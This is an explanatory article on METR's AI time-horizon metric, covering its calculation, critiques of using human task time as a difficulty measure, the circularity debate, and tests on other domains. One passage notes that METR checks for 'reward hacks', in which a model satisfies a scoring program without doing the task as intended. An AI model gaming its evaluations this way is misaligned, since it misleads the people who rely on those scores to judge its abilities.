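# METR's responses to critiques of its AI time-horizon metric

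## What the time horizon is and how METR computes it

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do without human help. Since March 2025 it has summarized the ability of leading AI models in a single figure, the "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour should have about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person one hour.

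Critics of the time-horizon metric point out that its test tasks come mostly from software work and are tidier than most real jobs. They also question the 50 percent success bar, how METR times the people who do the tasks, and the small number of long tasks. Some doubt that the trend supports forecasts years ahead. METR and its researchers have replied in posts, notes and revised estimates. Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the metric, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he still believes the core results, but that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions the evidence does not fully support.

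Most of the objections concern a particular step in the calculation, so it helps to know the steps first.

### Why METR counts in human time

AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which a model earns a percentage score. These scores are hard to compare across years because researchers keep changing benchmarks. A new benchmark is typically too hard for existing models at first, and researchers move on to a harder one once models improve enough to score near 100 percent. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and a 2025 model differ so much in ability that a test suited to one is far too easy or too hard for the other.

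In a 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein, a co-author of the original study, said the team wanted a single vertical axis on which to plot many years of progress. The time a task takes a person can serve as that axis because almost any task can be timed, from a three-second multiple-choice question to an engineering project that takes all day.

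The 50% time horizon of a model is the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Task length means the time a skilled human needs, as measured or estimated by METR, not the time the AI spends. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model works for two hours, or that someone could safely leave it alone for that long.

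Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for a model, so succeeding "half the time" reflects both how many of those tasks the model can do at all and how reliably it does them. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds at every attempt on roughly a third of the tasks, fails at every attempt on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

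Finally, METR needs a rule for what counts as one task. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems would take one person a thousand hours, but a thousand people could share the problems and finish in an hour. METR treats this as a one-hour task, repeated. It thinks of a long task as something like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

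### The tasks

METR first collects tasks that cover a very wide range of lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three sources, a collection now called TH1. Its successor, TH1.1, which METR (2026) released in January, has 228.

| Part of the suite | Tasks in TH1 | Tasks in TH1.1 | Typical human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds |
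| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 157 | 1 minute to 30 hours |
| RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) | 7 | 5 | 8 hours |
| Total | 170 | 228 | |

SWAA tasks are single steps that software developers take routinely, with little thought. In one, the model picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password: credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py or launcher_win.exe. In others, it completes a word of code, does simple arithmetic or decides which team at a company should look into an alert. METR wrote these tasks to extend its measurements back to the oldest models, for which even the shortest HCAST tasks, at about a minute, are too hard. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST. GPT-2 could not run in METR's testing software, so the researchers entered zeros for it on everything longer than SWAA. METR wrote the SWAA tasks without running any model on them, to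 avoid biasing their difficulty for or against AI.

Most of the suite comes from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. Each task comes with written instructions, usually some starting files, and a program that scores the result. One task, which takes a human about 56 minutes, gives the model data in one format and a few example files. The model has to work out the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them. The shortest tasks can be as easy as looking up a fact on Wikipedia, while those that take a human around eight hours begin to resemble valuable software projects.

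RE-Bench contains day-long problems in machine-learning research. In one, the model receives a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) are in a scrambled order, and it must restore as much of the network's original performance as it can. This takes some knowledge of how such networks behave and a lot of experimentation. METR assigns every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours because the human participants had eight hours to get the best score they could.

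Many of the tasks are similar to each other. HCAST, for instance, has a family of crossword tasks in which the grid is three squares wide in one version and five in another. A model that can do one can probably do the other, so ten crossword tasks provide much less information than ten unrelated tasks would. METR therefore groups similar tasks into families and gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of 16 has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family has a weight of 4, compared with 1 for a task in a family by itself. Large families still count for more than small ones, but by less than if every task were weighted equally. In a March 2026 modelling note, METR found that removing the weights changes the time horizons by less than 10 percent.

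### Human times and model attempts

Next, each task needs a length. For most tasks METR takes the geometric mean of the times of skilled people who completed the task successfully, and where no such time exists it relies on an estimate. (A geometric mean is an average on a logarithmic scale, so a single very slow attempt does not pull it up as much as it would an ordinary average.)

The AI models then attempt the same tasks. Each model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, such as Python and shell commands, and returns the results after each step. The model works until it submits an answer or uses up its budget. A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task. METR now gives the number as six on its results page.

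METR counts each attempt as a success or failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs, so METR sets a threshold at a human level of performance. On HCAST, the model must reach the target score that the human participants were aiming for, and on RE-Bench it must match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR's staff also check for "reward hacks", in which a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended, and correct the scores of those attempts.

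The result is a table with one row per task, showing how long the task takes a human and what share of attempts the model got right.

### From success rates to a time horizon

Models succeed at nearly all of the very short tasks and fail at most of the very long ones. METR describes the decline in between with an S-shaped curve, which it fits separately for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a given task, t is the length of that task, h is the time horizon, and the slope β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is one half when x is zero, which happens when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon.

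The formula uses the logarithm of task length because ratios of length matter more than differences. An extra minute is a much bigger change to a one-minute task than to a 500-minute task. With logarithms, every doubling of task length moves a model the same distance along the curve.

The value of β depends on the base of the logarithm, and METR has used two bases. METR's July 2025 post *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 on the original tasks. METR equates a slope of 0.25 with a 1.28-fold change in the odds of failure per doubling of task length, and since e^0.25 is 1.28, the slope in that post must be per doubling. The formula in the March 2026 note uses natural logarithms. A doubling is 0.693 units on the natural scale, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling equals 0.6/0.693, or about 0.87, in the note's units. All slopes below are per doubling, with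 logarithms to base 2.

Take a model with a time horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and ask how it should do on a 15-minute task. Sixty minutes is two doublings above 15, so log₂ 60 − log₂ 15 = 2. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.2, and the chance of success is

σ(1.2) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.2)) = 1/(1 + 0.30) ≈ 0.77.

A four-hour task lies two doublings above the time horizon, so the difference is −2 and the product is −1.2:

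σ(−1.2) = 1/(1 + e^(1.2)) = 1/(1 + 3.32) ≈ 0.23.

The imaginary model should therefore succeed in about 77 percent of attempts on 15-minute tasks and about 23 percent of attempts on four-hour tasks. Each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Its success rate declines gradually. It falls below 80 percent for tasks longer than about 12 minutes and is still 14 percent for an eight-hour task, which is eight times the model's time horizon.

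In reality METR knows the success rates and has to work backwards to h and β. It does this by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the pair of values that makes the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. In symbols, it maximises

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)],

where the sum runs over all tasks, S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p is the chance that the curve assigns to that task, and w is the family weight. For any single task the bracket is largest when p equals S. No S-shaped curve can match every task at once, so the best fit is a compromise that tends to follow the heavily weighted tasks more closely.

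Kwa and colleagues call the fit "fairly good" but point out a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks, which all take under a minute, and the longer HCAST tasks. Few tasks lie on either side of that gap, so it is hard to measure a model whose time horizon falls there.

The formula is close to a standard one from item response theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. METR instead bases the difficulty of each task directly on the time humans take to complete it. As a result, testing a new model never alters the time horizon of an old one, and the result is in minutes and hours instead of an abstract ability score. However, the method assumes that human time is a reasonable guide to what AI models find difficult.

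### Confidence intervals

A different set of tasks would have produced a somewhat different time horizon. METR estimates how different with a bootstrap, a procedure that creates many artificial data sets by drawing at random from the real one.

Because the data have three layers, the computer draws in three stages. It first picks task families at random, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It then picks tasks within each chosen family, and attempts at each chosen task, in the same way. Finally, it recalculates the weights, fits the curve again and records the new time horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the 95 percent confidence interval.

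Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, has an estimated time horizon of 56 minutes on the TH1 tasks, with an interval from 28 to 94 minutes. On TH1.1, the estimate is 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106. Uncertainty of up to a factor of two in either direction is normal for the metric, even in the middle of its range.

Errors in different models' time horizons are correlated. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's time horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend across models than in any single model's time horizon. The resampling behind these intervals also treats each task length as exact, so it ignores errors in the human times, as METR acknowledges in the March 2026 note.

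### The first result, and where the figures stand

METR announced its findings on 19 March 2025 in a post titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which was also the title of the first version of the paper. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested at the time, had a time horizon of about one hour, compared with about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019. When the researchers plotted the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date, the points fell close to a straight line, which meant that time horizons had grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months for six years. The current version of the paper, which covers a few later models, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 166 to 240.

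In the announcement, METR also described the raw results behind that one-hour figure. Models at the time succeeded almost every time at tasks that take humans under four minutes, and less than 10 percent of the time at tasks that take more than about four hours. In the worked example above, the chance of success falls below 10 percent only at around 13 hours. A model's time horizon and the average slope therefore give only a rough idea of how the model does on tasks far from the midpoint.

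These figures are now out of date. In its March 2026 note, METR reported a time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. That model was still the latest entry on 2 September.

### Where METR has answered its critics

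METR's replies are spread over several documents:

- 14 July 2025: METR estimates time horizons in other domains, including science questions, computer use and self-driving.
- August 2025: METR compares grading by automatic tests with grading by people who ask whether the work is usable, and finds that AI agents do much worse on the second.
- 22 January 2026: Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR, sets out the limitations of the metric and corrects common misreadings of it.
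- 29 January 2026: METR releases TH1.1, with more tasks, more long tasks and new estimates for 14 models.
- March 2026: METR tests how much the time horizons depend on the shape of the curve, the public tasks and errors in task lengths.
- Since 6 February 2026: METR maintains the live results page, which has a log of corrections and a long set of questions and answers.

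## Whether human time measures how hard a task is for AI

The time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI models. Some critics doubt this, and others suspect that the exponential trend comes from METR's method more than from the models. Many readers also misunderstand what METR means by the time horizon, and METR has tried to correct them.

### Common misreadings

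Kwa, in his note for METR, describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. It is a mistake to read it as the number of hours an AI can work alone. According to METR, AI agents finish sooner than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error, and they need to look up less.

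METR uses the word "serial" to rule out a second mistake, adding up short tasks and calling the total a long one. Its rule about the thousand maths problems also applies to searching for a few facts in ten million words of text. One person would need hundreds of hours to read it all, but the text could be split among many people or many AI calls. METR therefore claims only that human time indicates difficulty when the work can't be split up this way.

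Even for such tasks, length alone does not determine a model's chance of success. If it did, a model with a 50 percent chance on each of six attempts would succeed every time on only about one task in 64. GPT-5 does so on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Other factors, such as a task's subject or the skills it requires, must decide most of these cases. It is an open question how much they matter for a metric that uses only length.

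### Scholl's argument

Adam Scholl (2025), in *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, argues that it matters a great deal whether human time measures how hard a task is for AI. He begins by observing that tasks can be hard in very different ways. Digging a canal across Mexico by hand takes enormous physical energy. Factoring the first trillion digits of π takes computation, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine takes skill with people, and discovering the laws of electromagnetism takes scientific insight.

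Scholl then argues that measuring these in time does not make them amounts of a single thing. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen needed about three to get through the Northwest Passage, but Scholl sees no coherent sense in which Amundsen's achievement was three-fifths as hard as Shannon's. He also asks whether the measure helps explain differences between people, and can't think of any way to describe the unusual productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt as a long "time horizon". He accepts that longer tasks are often harder when all else is equal, but thinks all else is rarely equal.

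Scholl doesn't think METR could solve this problem by responding that it only measures software work, where tasks have more in common. Software engineering includes both making a web page and inventing the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A model's improvement at making web pages may be weak evidence of how close it is to inventing something like the transformer.

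Scholl then turns to how METR scores its tasks. To write an automatic test for a problem, someone has to know in advance what would count as a solution. He calls problems that can be tested this way "benchmarkable" and thinks they tend to be easier than others because their solutions lie closer to what people already know, though he allows for exceptions, including some famous open problems in mathematics. AI companies can also train models against these tests until the models perform well. Benchmarks would then be full of the tasks that current models do best, and scores would overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

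Scholl concludes that progress on METR's tasks provides little evidence about when AI will be able to transform the world. He compares using it to make such forecasts to using Paleolithic canoeing records to forecast the moon landing. He considers the case for the time horizon's predictive value weak, but does not rule out that it has some, since strange measures sometimes correlate with important things.

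At least one of his examples, the canal, would not count as a long task under METR's definition, because a thousand workers could dig it in parallel. His example of Shannon's five years is harder to dismiss.

### Replies to Scholl

One commenter under Scholl's essay interpreted METR's result as an observed regularity, similar to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more data and computing power. No basic principle guarantees that fewer prediction errors will make a model better at many other things, but in practice they do. On this view, METR can rely on its trend without a theory of difficulty, as long as the trend continues to hold. Scholl replied that there is more evidence for scaling laws than for the time-horizon trend, and that it is also unclear what scaling laws imply about the timing of future AI.

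Another commenter rejected the comparison with Newton and Watt. Working memory limits human thinking, the commenter argued, so it helps explain why some people perform better than others. Among aliens with vastly larger working memories, it might explain almost none of the differences in performance, because other constraints would matter more. By the same logic, a good measure of AI ability could be useless for comparing people. Scholl agreed that this was possible but said that humans are still our main source of evidence about capable agents.

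Megan Kinniment, who leads the creation of benchmarks at METR and is an author of the original paper, objected to a different point. Scholl had written in the discussion that METR's checks on whether its results apply elsewhere were very narrow, and mostly concerned whether a model could solve tasks by brute force. Kinniment quoted the paper's own list of checks:

- whether the 2023–2025 trend, without the SWAA tasks, matches the trend since 2019
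- whether models do worse on tasks that score higher on 16 "messiness" factors
- whether the trend appears on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems
- how models do on real issues from METR's own code

Scholl took back the remark about brute force but still found the checks narrow for a metric that people use to predict when AI will gain world-transforming abilities. A third participant reviewed each check and mostly agreed with him, because nearly all of the additional tasks are also software problems with clear answers.

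In a separate exchange, METR's Kinniment said she was most confident that there is some kind of exponential trend on METR's tasks, followed by the precise doubling time, the exact time horizons, and finally how far any of this applies to real software work. Scholl's argument is mainly about whether the results apply to real software work and about the much larger step from software to world-changing abilities, so it largely doesn't challenge the claim of an exponential trend on METR's tasks.

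One commenter defended human time more directly by describing what people do during a long task. They try an approach, see what happens, revise their understanding of the problem and try again. The number of possible paths grows quickly with each step, so a long task tests whether someone can search through them without losing track of the goal. Length might therefore matter for machines as well as people, at least if both solve problems in roughly this way.

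Tasks that take people longer may not be harder for AI. Another commenter gave the example of a pocket calculator. A calculator that displays ten digits can multiply any two five-digit numbers, which takes 25 single-digit multiplications by hand. It can't multiply a ten-digit number by a two-digit number, even though that takes only 20, because the answer doesn't fit. AI models are not calculators, but Kwa says in his note for METR that a job's price did not correlate with success on SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs with prices attached, and that he doesn't know why. Price should be a decent stand-in for the hours a job takes.

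### The charge of circularity

Someone who accepts human time as a scale might still doubt the exponential trend. In *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel, writing as shash42 (2025), suspected that METR's calculation produces such a trend almost automatically. His post also criticizes the small number of long tasks, but his objection to the calculation would apply even to a much larger suite.

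Goel estimated each model's time horizon from only its overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, ignoring which tasks it had solved. He assumed that success rates fall with task length along METR's S-shaped logistic curve, with the same slope for every model, and worked out the time horizon that would produce the observed accuracy. The resulting time horizons still grew exponentially. A model with the same overall accuracy would have received the same time horizon even if it had failed the short tasks and solved the long ones. Goel concluded that the trend follows "almost tautologically" from the assumption of a logistic curve, though he added that he is not a statistician and invited others to check.

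An imaginary suite of 15 tasks shows why this works. The first takes a human two seconds, and each of the others takes twice as long as the one before, so the last takes about nine hours. Suppose every model solves all tasks up to some length and none beyond it. A model that solves nine tasks has a time horizon of about 8.5 minutes. Solving ten raises it to about 17 minutes, and solving eleven to about 34. Each additional task raises the score by less than seven percentage points but doubles the time horizon. If the best model gains one task every seven months, its score rises in a straight line while its time horizon grows exponentially.

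But the lengths of the tasks do not determine how often models become able to solve another one. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that a new model continues the trend only if it solves the additional task at the right time. If models stopped improving for two years, the time horizon would stay flat during that time, whatever curve METR used. METR's procedure would not smooth out the plateau, because it fits each model without using its release date or any other model's results, as the formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) show.

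Kinniment, who said she was speaking for herself and not for METR, tested the charge by replacing the logistic curve with a straight line, fitted to each model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. Some of the lines fitted very badly and the error bars became huge, but the trend was still exponential. She said the trend arises because the task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores on those tasks have risen at a roughly steady rate. She added that models consistently do worse on longer tasks, which makes it reasonable to summarize their performance in one number.

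Another commenter had already tried a method that doesn't assume a particular curve. For each task length, he estimated a model's success rate from tasks of similar length, then kept every length where the data could not rule out a 50 percent rate. The resulting ranges were wider than METR's, because this method can't use results from much shorter or longer tasks, but the overall trend was similar. Goel replied that he was "updating toward the logistic fit not mattering".

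In the reply, Kinniment defends the trend but concedes much of what Goel had noticed. On METR's suite, exponential growth in time horizons and steady growth in raw scores are nearly the same fact in different units. Kwa also agrees that anyone who knows the task lengths can estimate a model's time horizon fairly well from its overall score. He did this himself for other benchmarks where he had no results on individual questions. He doesn't consider this a major flaw, because the slope varies widely between sets of tasks and can't be determined from the overall score.

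The concession would be more damaging if METR could change the trend just by choosing different task lengths. Whether METR can do this depends on how well length predicts success. If models reliably do worse on longer tasks, adding long tasks lowers every model's score but barely changes the length at which it succeeds half the time. If length has little to do with success, the score can still be converted into hours, as Goel showed, but the hours don't mean much.

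### How well length predicts success

The original paper plots the time each task takes humans, on a logarithmic scale, against the models' average success rate on that task. A straight line through the points has an R² of 0.83, which means that human time accounts for 83 percent of the variation in success rates between tasks.

Goel thought the line fitted well only because of the SWAA tasks, and he saw almost no pattern among tasks longer than a minute. A commenter then repeated the analysis without SWAA, using an AI model to run METR's published code. The slope barely changed, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 in the full set. But R² fell to 0.51, or 0.48 with HCAST alone. The commenter also tried a rank correlation, which measures whether longer tasks tend to have lower success rates without assuming a straight line. The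 results were almost the same, so the straight-line assumption didn't explain the weaker fit.

Kwa replied that R² should fall when the range of task lengths narrows. He gave the extreme case of a benchmark on which every task takes 47 minutes. Models would still do better on some tasks than on others, but length couldn't explain any of the differences, so R² would be zero even if length were an excellent guide to difficulty over a wider range. He said METR built SWAA partly to widen the range, and that if models were not better at shorter tasks, adding it would have lowered R² instead of raising it.

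This explains some of the drop, but perhaps not all. The TH1 tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, or roughly 17 doublings. Without SWAA they start at about a minute, which leaves about 11 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over each range and the points were equally scattered around the line, R² would fall from 0.83 to about 0.67. The actual figure is 0.51, which suggests that success rates are also more scattered around the line for the longer tasks. These assumptions are crude, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

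The higher number is useful for comparing models from GPT-2 onwards, which can do tasks ranging from seconds to hours in length. The lower one matters more for recent models, which mastered the SWAA tasks long ago. Among tasks that take more than a minute, length accounts for about half of the variation in average success, and the rest comes from other properties of the tasks or chance.

SWAA also makes the trend far less uncertain, because it lets METR include models from before 2023. Kinniment described an early chart based only on HCAST, with a few models released within six months of each other. When the team extended that trend by 12 months, the 95 percent confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 30 minutes to two years. In his note for METR, Kwa admits that SWAA is lower in quality than some other easy benchmarks. He thinks this is acceptable because the long-run trend would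 look much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds.

### What a doubling means

Most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Someone with twice your chess rating is not twice as good at chess, and an IQ of zero would not mean no intelligence. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that people often do arithmetic on such scores anyway, looking for speed-ups in trends that the scores can't establish. Time horizons seem to avoid this problem, since two hours is twice as long as one.

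A commenter under Goel's post accepted that a doubled time horizon is meaningful but doubted that it represents a doubling of ability. By his figures, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 percent on METR's tasks, compared with 70 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Converted to hours, these scores gave Opus 4.5 about twice the time horizon of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. A chart of raw scores would show a gain of about ten percentage points from a year of heavy investment, and the commenter did not think the best models had become three times as capable in that year. He also doubted that a person who solved 75 percent of the tasks would be three times as good an engineer as someone who solved 65 percent.

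Treating hours as a direct measure of ability gives even stranger results for later models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on TH1, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 11 hours and 59 minutes on TH1.1. By this measure, the gain of over seven hours between them would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

Kwa disagreed with part of this, arguing that an exponential relationship between complexity and time is natural because complicated tasks consist of several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the store, shopping and driving back. If each level of complexity combines several tasks from the level below, each step up multiplies the time required. Equal steps in complexity then multiply the time by equal factors, which appear as equal distances on METR's logarithmic scale.

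But Kwa agreed that an agent with twice the time horizon might not feel twice as good. On a long project, a user might have to step in half as often, but each time there would be about twice as much code to understand, and the failures would be more complicated. Users also have other work that the agent doesn't speed up. Kwa said he wouldn't be surprised if doubling the time horizon made people only about 1.2 times as fast, on average, on tasks much longer than the agent's time horizon. If that held for every doubling, an agent with eight times the time horizon would make them about 1.7 times as fast.

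That figure is a guess. Kwa writes in his note for METR that measuring it would require detailed records of how people work with AI, including the time they spend writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and writing code themselves.

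## The reliance on software tasks, and the test on other domains

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. AI models may be improving faster at this work than at anything else, in which case the trend would be weak evidence about most jobs.

Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, made this objection in the essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, soon after METR published its first results. Epoch AI asked why the best AI systems have automated so little if they can do most tasks that take a person an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet billions of people still write their own. Epoch AI attributed this partly to the 50 percent success bar and the background knowledge that real jobs require, but thought the reliance on software tasks was probably the most important reason.

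Researcher Tamay Besiroglu pointed out that if METR had tested chess instead of software, a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days, and today's chess programs time horizons of decades. Epoch AI admits that the conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative. Even so, nobody would have used the result to predict when computers could write software.

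Modern AI provides less extreme examples. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple desktop computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73 percent of them, while the best AI system at the time completed a little over 40 percent. Conversely, models could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read, though METR excludes such tasks under its rule about work that can be split up.

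Epoch AI also notes that by some measures only about 35 percent of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, and software is a smaller share. It accepts that METR found exponential improvement on software-like tasks, but doubts that METR's researchers would claim more. METR warns on its results page that an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

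### Why METR chose software

David Rein gave three reasons for using software tasks in his interview with AXRP. The dangers that most concern METR depend on AI being good at programming, hacking and AI research, so it wants to measure those skills. AI developers also concentrate on these fields. Finally, software tasks are easier to build and score, because METR's researchers are software engineers and a program can check whether code works much more easily than whether a short story is good.

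Rein agreed that the developers' focus is "a legitimate concern", because results from the fields they care about most will overstate what AI can do elsewhere. But if the training methods that work for software are general, companies might be able to apply them to other jobs fairly easily once they have a commercial reason to. He considers it an open question how general these methods are.

A suite of mostly software tasks therefore suits METR's original purpose of warning about particular dangers. The objection is much stronger against people who use the trend to forecast the automation of the whole economy.

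### How METR tested other domains

For its July 2025 study of other domains, METR mostly reused existing results. It looked for benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and offered some way to estimate how long the tasks take people. It settled on nine. Few had good human times, so METR used whatever it could find:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
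| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| MATH | Maths competition problems | Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 problems and got 24 right |
| Mock AIME | US maths contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes | Estimate of how test-takers should divide their time |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times when practicing for job interviews: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems |
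| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Using websites | Records of human attempts |
| RLBench | Robot tasks | Length of demonstrations |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

On some benchmarks, METR also increased the estimated length of tasks that people often failed. It estimated the total time people would spend if they tried the task one after another until somebody succeeded. This greatly lengthened the hardest maths questions. METR assumed that the longest AIME question takes five times as long as the shortest, which puts the longest at about 24 minutes. It also assumed that a strong contestant has only a 10 percent chance of solving the last question, so the adjusted length is about four hours. METR did not adjust its own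 software tasks this way, because people had often failed those for reasons that don't apply to AI. It notes that this may make software time horizons look short by comparison.

METR then converted the scores into time horizons. When it had results for individual tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard ones, it could fit both the time horizon and the slope, much as it does for its own suite. For multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

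For benchmarks that report only an overall score, METR took a shortcut like Goel's and assumed a fixed slope of 0.6, the average from its own tasks.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which take people 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. A model with a time horizon of one hour should succeed about 77, 50 and 23 percent of the time, for an average score of 50 percent. If its time horizon were two hours, it should succeed about 86, 65 and 35 percent of the time, for an average of 62 percent. A model that scores 62 percent therefore gets a time horizon of two hours.

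The assumed slope matters most when a score is very high or very low. On the same three tasks, a score of 90 percent gives a time horizon of about 19 hours with a slope of 0.6, but only about 7 hours with a slope of 1.2. METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut greatly overstated the lead of OpenAI's o4-mini over earlier models. The shortcut was more accurate on METR's own tasks, where its estimates were usually within 25 percent of the full method's.

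METR also excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, because the time a task takes humans then hardly predicts whether a model succeeds. At that slope, tasks have to become about 47 times longer before a model's success rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, compared with five times longer at a slope of 0.6. METR could not apply this rule to OSWorld because it could not estimate slopes there.

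Self-driving required a different method, in which METR treated an hour of driving as a one-hour task that Tesla's software passes if the human driver doesn't have to take over. METR took the average distance between takeovers from a website that combines surveys with data from tracking apps, and converted it to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If takeovers happen at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This equals one half when t is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k, which METR used as the time horizon.

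### The results

METR's estimates describe models available by the first half of 2025:

| Domain | Sources | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Science, maths and coding | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | Time horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | Time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, growing at a similar rate |
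| Self-driving | Tesla's software | About 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months |
| Video | Video-MME, CG-Bench | Length predicts success too weakly to give a time horizon |

METR's software tasks were in the middle of the first group, so the original result was not specific to METR's task suite. No domain showed growth clearly slower than exponential, although Tesla's software improved several times more slowly than models did at maths.

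Computer use was about two years behind, possibly because models had trouble with the mouse. OSWorld's developers examined 550 failures and found that more than 75 percent involved clicks in the wrong place. METR noted that this may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure as text. Physical work may be even further behind. In his note for METR, Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

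### When length does not predict success

The video benchmarks failed METR's test because models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 percent of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that decline continued, the score would reach 50 percent only for videos more than 1,000 minutes long, far longer than any in the benchmark.

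One explanation is that a video's length is a bad estimate of how long a person needs to answer a question about it, since people can skip to the relevant part. METR therefore tried CG-Bench, which records how much of each video someone has to watch to answer. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on all 3,000 questions. Each doubling of the length of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect.

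METR suspects that questions about longer videos do not take more steps to answer. A question such as who entered the room first can have the same structure whether the video lasts one minute or an hour. In a long programming task, each additional step is another chance to fail. If this is right, length predicts difficulty only where longer tasks require more steps that depend on each other. METR could not find human times for the video questions, so it couldn't rule out that those times would have predicted success better than video length did.

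SWE-Lancer is a more awkward case, because METR expected its freelance software jobs to resemble HCAST, yet price did not predict the success of OpenAI's o1 on them. Price may be a poor guide to hours, since clients also pay for urgency or rare skills, or hours may be a poor guide to difficulty on these jobs. The data don't include human completion times, so it isn't possible to tell which explanation is right. METR advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from prices and suggests reporting the share of the available money a model earns, or its score.

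### Limits of the evidence

METR's study provides decent evidence that time horizons also grow exponentially on tasks other than METR's own, but it does not show how long they are in most jobs. METR points out that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, and that the study's benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

Apart from the self-driving data, all of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which METR expects to be easier than real work in the same field. Like Scholl, METR points out that tasks that take little effort to score are easy to train models on. The choice of subjects may also bias the result, because researchers tend to build a benchmark when they expect models to make progress on it soon. A field where AI is making little progress may not have one, so the absence of slow growth among METR's benchmarks is weaker evidence than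 it seems.

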